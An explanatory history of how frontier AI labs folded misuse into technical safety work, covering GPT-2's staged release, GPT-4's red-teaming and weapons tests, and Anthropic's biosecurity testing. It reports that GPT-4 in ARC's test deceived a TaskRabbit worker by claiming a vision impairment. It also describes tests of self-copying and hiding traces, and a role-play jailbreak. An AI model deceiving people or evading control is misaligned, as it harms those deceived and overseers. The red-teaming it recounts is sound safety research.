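# Why frontier AI labs brought misuse back into technical safety after 2022

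## How misuse was left out of technical AI safety, 2016–2022

Technical AI safety is the part of machine learning research that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm by improving how engineers train, test and monitor them. AI policy pursues the same goal through laws, company rules and decisions about what to publish. People in both fields sort harms largely by who, if anyone, intended them.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a badly specified, trained or built system, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because the straight path is quicker. Misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose, against the developer's wishes, as when someone hides a bomb in the same robot and sends it after a politician. Misalignment means that the AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described a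 case, hypothetical at the time, in which an AI agent learns to deceive people because deception wins their approval, and plans well enough to hide this from whoever monitors it.

By 2025 the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, treated misuse as an equal part of their technical safety work. Google DeepMind's agenda of that year, for example, lists it as one of four risk areas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known list of technical safety problems from 2016, includes only problems that involve accidents. The paper also acknowledges that misuse matters, so misuse was not left off the list out of ignorance.

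### Accidents and the cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when a badly designed AI system is used in the real world. Such behavior can arise when designers choose the wrong objective function (the formula that scores a system's behavior and that the system is trained to maximize), are careless about the learning process, or make some other implementation error. More loosely, an accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected.

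"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) aimed partly to change the tone of the subject. It argued that public discussion of accidents had become needlessly speculative by dwelling on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. It presented five problems that researchers could start running experiments on immediately, and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

Two of the five problems come from a wrong objective. The first is negative side effects. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across the room, the robot has no reason to spare the vase in its way. The second is reward hacking, in which the robot scores well without doing its job, for instance by disabling its vision so that it sees no mess. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who can tell good behaviour from bad but can't practically check often. The robot should throw away a candy wrapper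 and put aside a stray phone, but it can't ask the office staff about every object. The last two problems arise in learning. Safe exploration means that the robot may experiment with mopping strategies but must not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with surroundings unlike those of training, since habits that are harmless in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

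If researchers solved all five problems, the robot would spare the vases, report messes honestly, ask when it should, experiment with care and adapt to the factory. Someone could still buy it to carry a bomb into a ministry, and the solutions would, if anything, make it more dependable for that purpose. Each of the five problems concerns a difference between what the designer wanted and what the robot did. Misuse involves a conflict between what the developer and the user want, which a better objective function for cleaning doesn't resolve.

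OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published the same day as the paper, described accident prevention as making sure that AI systems do what people actually want. As a definition of safety, this doesn't specify which people, so a robot that does exactly what a bomber wants would qualify as safe.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) acknowledges misuse but focuses on accidents. It strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then introduces accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end it lists six neighbouring topics, including "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning systems to attack or harm people. A footnote distinguishes abuse from security. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking someone else's legitimate system, which is a security problem, while a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" program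 to break into websites controls the system, which is abuse. The paper therefore defined misuse clearly in 2016, but apart from the footnote it gave the subject only one line and one reference, to an open letter on autonomous weapons. It also mentions in passing that public discussion often used the name "AI safety" for work on accident risk, which left everything else as a related topic.

The choice also rested on a technical judgement. Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow as systems gained autonomy and direct control over the world, for example over industrial processes. They thought that systems that only made recommendations to human users had relatively limited potential for harm. This is sensible for accidents, because the user can catch an error before acting on it. It fails for misuse, because the user is the source of the danger and the system may provide exactly the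 help they lacked. The language models that later worried the labs mostly gave output to human users rather than controlling anything directly.

### What the 2015 priorities said about security

*AI Magazine* had published a broader list a year earlier, in 2015, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The document set out the research behind an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Tegmark. It divides computer science research on robust AI into four strands: verification (proving that a system meets its formal specification), validity (making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave badly), security and control.

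Security was therefore a technical strand in 2015, on a par with the others. Russell and colleagues focused mostly on protecting AI systems from outsiders. They defined the problem as intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties, and recommended work on software without exploitable flaws. They also foresaw that attackers would probably use machine learning in cyberattacks, and proposed machine learning tools for detecting intrusions and analysing malware. The strand does not mention authorised customers with bad intentions. The document's plainest question about misuse, whether autonomous weapons would become the favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists, appears under law and ethics. In the long-term half of the document, part of the security discussion is about "containers" for AI systems whose own behaviour might be undesirable.

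The 2016 paper thus left out security research, which an earlier agenda had included. That agenda had not covered misuse by a product's own users.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper, soon co-authored a long report on misuse, the subject that paper had left out. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and a few other organisations, and built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. It drew the same line as the 2016 paper between unintended harm, which the AI safety literature dealt with, and harm done intentionally by people using AI, which was the report's own subject.

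"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered threats over about the next five years in three domains. Digital security included hacking and fraud, physical security included drones and robots, and political security included surveillance and disinformation. The report had no separate domain for biological weapons, which came to dominate the labs' misuse work after 2022.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) used spear phishing to show how AI could expand attacks. A fraudulent message tailored to its victim works better than a generic one, but someone has to research the victim and write it, so attackers must choose between good messages and many messages. If software does the research and writing, they no longer have to choose. More people can then carry out the attack, each of them can do it more often, and they can go after targets that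 were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to give low-skilled people abilities that had required high skill, which labs would later call uplift and try to measure. The 2018 report illustrated this forecast with scenarios but did not measure how much any system helped an attacker.

One scenario in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) involves a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb. The robot is the same make as those used by a ministry, and it enters the building by following them in from the underground car park at night. The next day it cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace it to an office supply shop in Potsdam but cannot identify the buyer, who paid cash. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) endangered people when its design was faulty,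 whereas the 2018 scenario attributes the harm to the buyer's misuse of a sound product.

Frontier labs later adopted several of the report's remedies. Brundage and colleagues recommended red-teaming, the computer security practice of deliberately attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. They suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some results before publishing them. They also raised "central access", in which customers use a model through its owner's servers and never receive the model itself. Red-teaming and formal verification, which they listed next to it, are technical work. Most of the other proposals concerned norms, publication and cooperation with governments, and many were questions for further study.

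Participants at the 2017 workshop feared that technical researchers would be reluctant to engage with misuse, since an association with malicious use might tarnish the field and lead to less funding or premature regulation. This helps explain why those researchers had avoided misuse, although the evidence is a worry voiced by some well-placed people, and nobody surveyed the researchers themselves. The motive is unrelated to whether misuse is a tractable research problem.

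### GPT-2 as a question of publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model over concerns about malicious applications and publish a much smaller one. It suggested that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or faked social media posts. Amodei and Brundage both co-wrote the post, which discusses these dangers under the headings "Policy implications" and "Release strategy".

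Over the next nine months OpenAI let the model out in stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the sequence:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| Nine months after the first release | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the pauses to look for misuse of the smaller models before it published a larger one. Its staff sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people able to program a tool such as a spambot, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They then watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to understand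 little about machine learning.

This is decent evidence about the two lower tiers but almost none about the highest. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-level groups are hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. Four universities and institutes studied the model as partners, and one of them examined how it might be useful to terrorists and extremists.

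Some of the work was technical, such as research by OpenAI and its partners on how well people and software can recognise machine-written text. But detection deals with text that a model has already produced, and the main safeguard was to withhold the larger models' weights, the files that hold the trained parameters. In August 2019 OpenAI described staged release and sharing with partners as a likely foundation of "responsible publication".

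Withholding had obvious weaknesses as a safeguard. A group at Brown University built and published a similar model while the staged release was still going on, and OpenAI conceded that secrecy could not work once it had described and released the smaller version. Many academics disliked the decision for other reasons. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported a largely negative reaction among language researchers. He wrote that some thought the model was nothing special and saw no reason for the secrecy except publicity. Withholding also failed quickly in a later case. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

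### Rules for paying customers

OpenAI changed how it released its models with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one to businesses. Selling access still let OpenAI limit misuse, because a company that runs a model on its own machines can cut off a customer but can't recall a model it has published. When it announced the API, OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used it for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and it began with a private trial. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous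 to make public’* also gives oversight of who was using the technology, and for what, as one reason for selling access this way.

This was "central access" in practice, and it meant that OpenAI handled misuse through its product's terms. By November 2021, OpenAI barred projects that would let others knowingly generate hateful, violent, sexually explicit or political content, according to a news digest from the First Amendment Coalition. The company also offered developers a free filter for profanity and hate speech.

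Experience with customers corrected some of the 2019 guesses about misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that misuse through the API often took different forms from those the company had feared most. OpenAI also said it was building new benchmarks and classifiers (programs that sort text by type) because existing evaluations of language models were limited. The paper's title still lists "safety" and "misuse" separately.

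OpenAI's best practices for companies that deploy language models also separate misuse from unintended harm, and recommend different tools for each. According to the summary in SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, a company should guard against misuse by publishing usage guidelines and terms of use and building systems to enforce them. Against unintended harm, OpenAI recommended documenting a model's weaknesses and reducing unsafe behaviour through methods such as learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Roughly speaking, companies were to address accidents by changing the model and misuse by setting rules for customers. The division was never exact, since filters use machine learning and enforcement systems have to be engineered, but before 2023 labs did not count misuse work among the research problems they called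 safety.

### Attackers on the research list again

By then, attackers had returned to the published research agenda. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which first appeared in September 2021, was presented as a revised and expanded successor to the 2016 list. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI had worked on both. Only one of the 2021 paper's four headings, alignment, concerns the system's goals. Attackers appear under the other three: robustness includes resistance to adversaries who craft inputs to fool a model, monitoring includes detecting malicious use, and systemic safety includes defence against cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

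The passages on monitoring come closest to what frontier labs did afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that malicious actors might use AI systems for social manipulation, cyberattacks or research on novel weapons. They proposed detectors that would notice unusual use, trigger a fail-safe and alert a human. They noted that familiar kinds of misuse are easier to catch, which gives attackers a reason to invent new ones. They also urged large research groups to scan models for unobserved hazardous abilities, because abilities can appear unplanned as models grow. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, could do arithmetic that no one had set out to teach them. If a scan found a dangerous ability, researchers were to prevent the model from learning it or find a way to make the model forget it, which would address misuse by changing the model itself, something terms of service cannot do.

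This proposal came from four researchers, two of them at Berkeley, and committed no lab to anything. But it shows that some researchers classed misuse as technical safety before the labs did so after 2022. Defence against outside attackers was a technical safety topic in 2015, was left off the 2016 list, and was included again by 2021. Misuse by a model's own users had no such earlier place in technical safety. It was treated as a neighbouring topic in 2016 and later as a matter for policy and terms of service, often by the same people who worked on accidents, so its return to technical safety was mainly a return of their attention. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, according to the safety report it published with the model, began testing it against deliberate attack.

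## GPT-4 and its chemical and biological testing, 2022–2023

In 2019 OpenAI worried mostly about harmful text, such as fake news, spam and abusive posts, which a model can write with little more than fluent English. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, raised a further problem because it could answer many questions about chemistry, biology and medicine correctly.

### Knowledge of many fields in one model

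OpenAI gave GPT-4 a range of exams meant for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the results with those of the previous model, GPT-3.5, and uses percentiles to rank both models among human candidates.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated US bar exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 31st–33rd percentile | 99th–100th percentile |
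| Advanced Placement chemistry | 22nd–46th percentile | 71st–88th percentile |
| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 53% | 75% |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |

OpenAI did no special training for these exams. It trained the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of public and licensed documents, and knowing some chemistry helps to predict the next words in a chemistry textbook. A minority of the exam questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. The scores still need a little caution because exams test only what a candidate can write down, and a working chemist can do much more than that.

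A library contains more information than GPT-4, but readers have to find the right book and understand it. GPT-4 explains its answer in plain language and takes follow-up questions, and OpenAI offered it to the general public. If a hospital doctor and a poisoner both ask how nerve agents stop people breathing, they get the same correct answer. Whether that answer leads to harm depends on who is asking, which the company rarely knows. Any resulting harm wouldn't be an accident in the sense of the 2016 list, because nothing has gone wrong with the model's objective or training.

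OpenAI also couldn't be sure in advance what the model could do. It used models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power or less to accurately predict GPT-4's overall error on text and its score on a set of coding problems. But it conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, so people had to test GPT-4 to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### The drug-discovery experiment

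Five months before GPT-4 finished training, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that used machine learning to look for new drugs, published a very different demonstration of how AI might help with chemical weapons. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak about how others might misuse AI drug-discovery tools. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the first page of the paper that followed, which he wrote with Fabio Urbina and two colleagues. They admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

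The company's model, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them. It normally rewards a predicted effect on the disease and penalises predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty, so the model rewarded toxicity too. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the known weapons. In the terms of the 2016 list, the objective function had no fault, because it correctly specified what a poisoner would want.

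The team neither made nor tested any of the molecules, and decided against narrowing the list further by computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University's biodefence programme told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed at things that seemed possible in theory. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. Neither objection rules out the narrower reading in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug design, that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, whether or not these molecules would have been poisonous.

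Generating the possible weapons was easy for specialists. Urbina and Ekins already had the generator and toxicity models, and they could interpret the output, which gave chemical structures but no instructions for making them. One of the researchers thought that someone with programming and machine learning skills could build something similar in a weekend, according to an interview with The Verge in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours*. That is a worryingly low barrier for people with those skills, but it still excludes most of the public, and anyone who built such a system would then need a good chemist to make the compounds.

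The researchers' proposed remedies suit a tool of this kind. Ekins recommended more ethics training for scientists, access through an API, and a waiting list like the one OpenAI first used for GPT-3. A company whose customers are pharmaceutical chemists can reasonably ask for their credentials. But OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-4 to everybody, so it had to build most of the limits into the model and the software around it.

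The experiment got a lot of official attention. Ekins lists contact with the White House in March 2022, an invitation from a US defence agency in August and a call from the FBI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. OpenAI began recruiting experts on chemical and biological risks, also in August 2022. The timing is consistent with the experiment having influenced OpenAI, but OpenAI gave other reasons for choosing these subjects.

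### Fifty experts and an unguarded model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes how the company recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4. They came from chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, as well as law, education, healthcare, fairness and alignment research. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier AI systems had shown risks there and partly because users were becoming interested in them. It admitted that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

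Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times. Each tester had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, a short time to cover subjects ranging from plagiarism to nuclear weapons.

The testers used several versions of GPT-4. The most important for the weapons tests was an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few protections. If the finished model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal worked that time, but not how much help the model could have given. The early version answered, so testers could judge the answer. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies military uses of AI, spent about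 10 hours testing, mostly on a version without the safety training, according to *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023).

### What the weapons tests found

The weapons tests covered the nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical domains. Testers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could supply the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse such a weapon. They put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines and compared the results. OpenAI reported that research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy.

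OpenAI assessed what GPT-4 added to what people could already find with a search engine. The model had learned largely from public text, so a count of the dangerous facts it could produce would have included many already available in a university library. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could quickly produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. It concluded that the information would probably be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

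Some findings went beyond looking up information. The model could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials, which a search engine doesn't do, and give useful information about equipment and companies. It could also redesign some harmful compounds that were already public and identify mutations that change a pathogen's ability to cause disease.

Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained mistakes that could have delayed or ruined a weapons project. Longer answers had more errors, and the model did particularly badly when asked for instructions with many steps. It also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

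These results support a weaker conclusion about beginners than OpenAI drew. The testers were experts who could recognize and discard wrong answers. Beginners have more to gain from a clear explanation but are also more likely to believe a persuasive mistake. No beginners took part in the comparison OpenAI described, so the claim that they would benefit most was the testers' informed guess. Testing it required controlled trials, which researchers ran later.

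OpenAI also didn't say how many questions or testers the comparison included, or give an average for the time saved. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher who led this part of the work, wrote on Twitter that the company wanted to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors. That is a good reason to withhold the questions but a weak one for omitting the averages. Gaulkin, reporting Kahn's experience, wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed with other methods, though he may have meant only her sessions. The saving of "several hours" in "some cases" should be treated only as an observation from an exploratory exercise.

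Research time is also a small part of what it takes to make a weapon. OpenAI itself pointed out that information alone isn't enough, and that equipment and materials are often hard to get. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks noted that the card didn't describe the model giving the scientific steps that follow acquiring materials, such as developing a pathogen and finding a way to spread it. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle, but he was uneasy about anything that shortened it.

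Kahn's verdict depended on the subject. She told Murgia that she hadn't expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. But she told Gaulkin, about weapons in general, "I didn't think it was that scary." Both remarks seem compatible with the card's account, in which GPT-4 was better than people expected but still far from good enough.

### Andrew White's nerve agent

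A month after the launch, the Financial Times published an account that appears to contradict OpenAI's statement that testers got no new substances out of the model. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, told the newspaper that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He said he had also connected the model to plug-ins that supplied it with scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and that it had found a place to make the compound. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* confirms that White was a tester with direct access, whom OpenAI paid to try to make the model do something bad.

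Part of the answer is in a different chapter of the card from the weapons findings. There, OpenAI described a tester who connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools that searched the literature, looked up molecules, proposed modifications to a compound and checked whether a supplier sold the result. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative chemicals that were for sale. OpenAI acknowledged that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. It didn't name the tester, but White is among the people it thanked, and the set-up closely resembles the one he described to Murgia.

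So the card's negative finding probably refers to GPT-4 by itself, while White's account refers to GPT-4 with specialised software that did part of the chemistry. White also used a different verb from the card, saying that the model suggested a compound. Murgia doesn't report that anyone made it or measured its toxicity. Like Urbina's 40,000 molecules, it was a candidate on paper, though an expert in the field took it seriously.

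This mostly reconciles the two accounts. Murgia's article doesn't make clear whether the plug-ins helped White design the compound or only find a manufacturer. If GPT-4 proposed a new nerve agent unaided, OpenAI's statement either was wrong or depended on a strict reading of "engineer". Neither account includes White's exchange with GPT-4, so outsiders can't settle the point.

The chemistry tools also weaken the contrast between GPT-4 and a specialised model like MegaSyn. Someone who couldn't operate drug-design software might be able to tell a language model, in ordinary English, to operate it for them. White didn't show that a beginner could do this, since he knew what to ask for and could recognise a good answer. But the testers whom Murgia interviewed shared a concern about connecting models to outside sources, and White's case helps explain why. Obtaining the chemicals could still be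 an obstacle. When the tester described in the card tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, though OpenAI couldn't say how reliable such checks were.

### A test of misalignment in the same process

The experts OpenAI recruited to red-team GPT-4 included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems doing what their developers intend. ARC was worried about what the model itself might do. A system can reach almost any goal more easily with more money and computing power, and can't reach it once switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal might try to gain resources and avoid shutdown. ARC tested whether GPT-4 had the abilities needed to do this.

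Its researchers put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, given a cloud computer and a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The individual tasks included installing another language model on a new server, hiding the program's traces and carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person.

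In the best-known episode, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a stranger to complete a task, but since ARC's researchers had given it the task, it is poor evidence that the model had aims of its own.

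ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI called the result preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task and did not test the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that limited the earlier ones.

The phishing task shows how close the two kinds of risk had become. OpenAI's cybersecurity testers also found that GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing messages if it had enough background on the target. They were concerned about criminals rather than the model itself, which was ARC's concern, but both groups needed to know whether GPT-4 could write the email. Testers can measure what a system can do without first deciding whether a person or the model would want it done. The 2016 list had separated abuse from accidents, but OpenAI's list of safety challenges for GPT-4 puts weapons proliferation and "risky emergent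 behaviors" a few lines apart, and one group of outside experts examined both.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and to decide which automatic tests to build. The retraining relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-4 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. If trainers rank refusing a request for a poison above fulfilling it, GPT-4 learns to refuse similar requests.

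GPT-4 still gave bad answers where the trainers' instructions were vague, and it refused some innocent requests. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward, a GPT-4 classifier that compared each answer with a written set of rules and sorted it into categories such as proper refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content and safe replies. To teach GPT-4 which requests were acceptable, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but harmless ones, and rewarded GPT-4 for answering those.

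The company also trained classifiers to spot new kinds of dangerous content and used their results to monitor customers. Human reviewers checked the classifiers' work, and users who kept asking for forbidden material received warnings, suspensions or, in severe cases, bans. The bans continued the old rules for paying customers. Refusal training and classifiers were machine learning work, so researchers could measure the errors and try to reduce them.

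By GPT-4, OpenAI no longer kept to its earlier approach of changing the model to prevent unintended harm and setting rules for customers to prevent misuse. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it collected pairs of better and worse answers and used them to train its reward models. It used much the same method, with different training data, to stop the model from helping a poisoner.

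OpenAI reported that, after its fixes, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure covers all forbidden categories together, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for weapons. Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. Murgia also wrote that the findings had allowed OpenAI to ensure that results like White's wouldn't appear in the public version. OpenAI's own claims were more modest, and it published examples of jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version, including one that told the model to play a character who does the opposite of what it normally would.

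Refusal training has a more basic limit: it changes which questions GPT-4 answers but doesn't remove the model's knowledge. GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after training from human feedback, so its knowledge came from the first stage, when it learned to predict text. OpenAI accepted this and described the dangerous abilities as "latent". "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the 2021 successor to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had suggested keeping hazardous abilities out of a model in the first place or making the model forget them. OpenAI did remove one kind of document, erotica, before training GPT-4.

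As long as OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, users were subject to both refusals and monitoring. Burden told Gaulkin that if the unprotected version ever became public, "all bets are off", because anyone with enough resources could train it further on chemistry. A leak was plausible, since a language model from Meta had leaked earlier that year.

### Whether product concerns explain the tests

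A simpler explanation for all this work is that OpenAI was about to launch a product and wanted to know what embarrassing or illegal things it might write, as a company with a new chatbot naturally would. On this view, misuse got technical attention because the product had become good enough to sell widely, and nobody had to change their mind about what AI safety means.

Much of the testing covered concerns that any large internet company would recognise and that need no further explanation. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi for religious and gender bias and found overt stereotypes, Murgia reported. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University tried to get it to recommend conversion therapy, and it objected. OpenAI's automatic tests measured hate speech and advice on self-harm or illegal acts, all of which the company's content policy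 forbade. Most of the prompts used to train the model to refuse came from customers, with their consent.

Product concerns can also explain why the public version refuses questions about weapons. A chatbot that helps with a nerve agent is terrible publicity, and the Financial Times opened its story with White's compound and mentioned the stereotypes only later. A company could want to prevent such coverage without holding any view about catastrophic risk.

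But concerns about publicity and customers explain the design of the weapons tests badly. To avoid a bad headline, OpenAI only needed to check that the launch version refused dangerous requests. It didn't need to find out what an unprotected version could do, or to time it against a search engine, since the story would be just as bad if Google had the same information. That comparison is useful to someone who wants to know whether the model makes an attack more likely. ARC's test is even harder to explain as product work, because it examined whether GPT-4 might copy itself to another server, which customers weren't complaining about.

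Outside observers found the weapons tests unusual at the time. Gaulkin thought GPT-4's might be the first Silicon Valley product announcement to cite NATO's definition of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Burden had seen policy papers on such risks but no concrete results for a real system. This novelty suggests that OpenAI wasn't following a routine that software companies already had. But novelty alone doesn't refute the product explanation, because earlier models knew less chemistry and there was less to test.

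The model's abilities and the people considering them together explain the testing better than either does alone. GPT-4 had enough knowledge to make misuse worth testing for, and OpenAI turned to experts who already took severe risks seriously, which it partly acknowledged when it described the bias in its selection. One of the testers was Dan Hendrycks, whose 2021 list had urged large research groups to scan their models for hazardous abilities. OpenAI did not credit any government or customer with requesting the weapons tests, so it seems to have begun them on its own initiative. However, almost all the evidence about its motives comes from OpenAI itself, which had reasons to present its launch as careful.

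OpenAI continued to use outside testers after GPT-4. For GPT-4o, launched in 2024, it worked with more than 100 of them from 29 countries, and the *GPT-4o System Card* describes this as building on the GPT-4 exercise. But in March 2023 OpenAI had not settled how bad a test result would have to be before it changed the company's plans. The GPT-4 card recommends that, above some "safety critical threshold", developers should have to assure themselves that a model is safe enough, but it doesn't define the threshold or explain how to measure it.

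## Anthropic's biology tests and the first capability thresholds, 2023–2024

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, spent much of the first half of 2023 on biology tests similar to those OpenAI had run on GPT-4. In September it published the steps it would take if a future model scored too high on such tests. Dario Amodei, its chief executive and co-founder, was the first author of the 2016 list that left out misuse.

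### Six months with biosecurity experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is a short public account of the biology project that omits details the company thought too sensitive to publish. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful information out of its model, such as how to design or acquire a biological weapon.

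Anthropic's biology tests began with threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about. The testers had to work out which information was dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and consistent a model's answers would have to be to enable the harm. One alarming answer is weak evidence of danger because an attack often requires many correct pieces of information.

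The experts used a secure interface that lacked the monitoring and enforcement tools on Anthropic's public products. They had to learn to jailbreak the model, so it apparently still refused some requests. They were therefore more likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge than OpenAI's testers, who had a version of GPT-4 with few protections.

Anthropic reported that current models could sometimes give accurate, detailed and useful answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas it studied but more common in others. Larger models did better, and the company expected software tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than they could with only the internet, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing fast enough to become a real danger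 within two to three years.

Anthropic published no scores, so outsiders cannot check the claims behind "sometimes" and "small". The comparison with the internet also seems to have been a judgement, since Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up over a search engine as future research.

Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, gave a Senate forum a fuller account of this kind of testing that December in his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023). He wrote that Anthropic had originally approached his company, which had worked with language model developers since February. He was probably describing part of the same project, since the dates fit, though Anthropic didn't name its experts.

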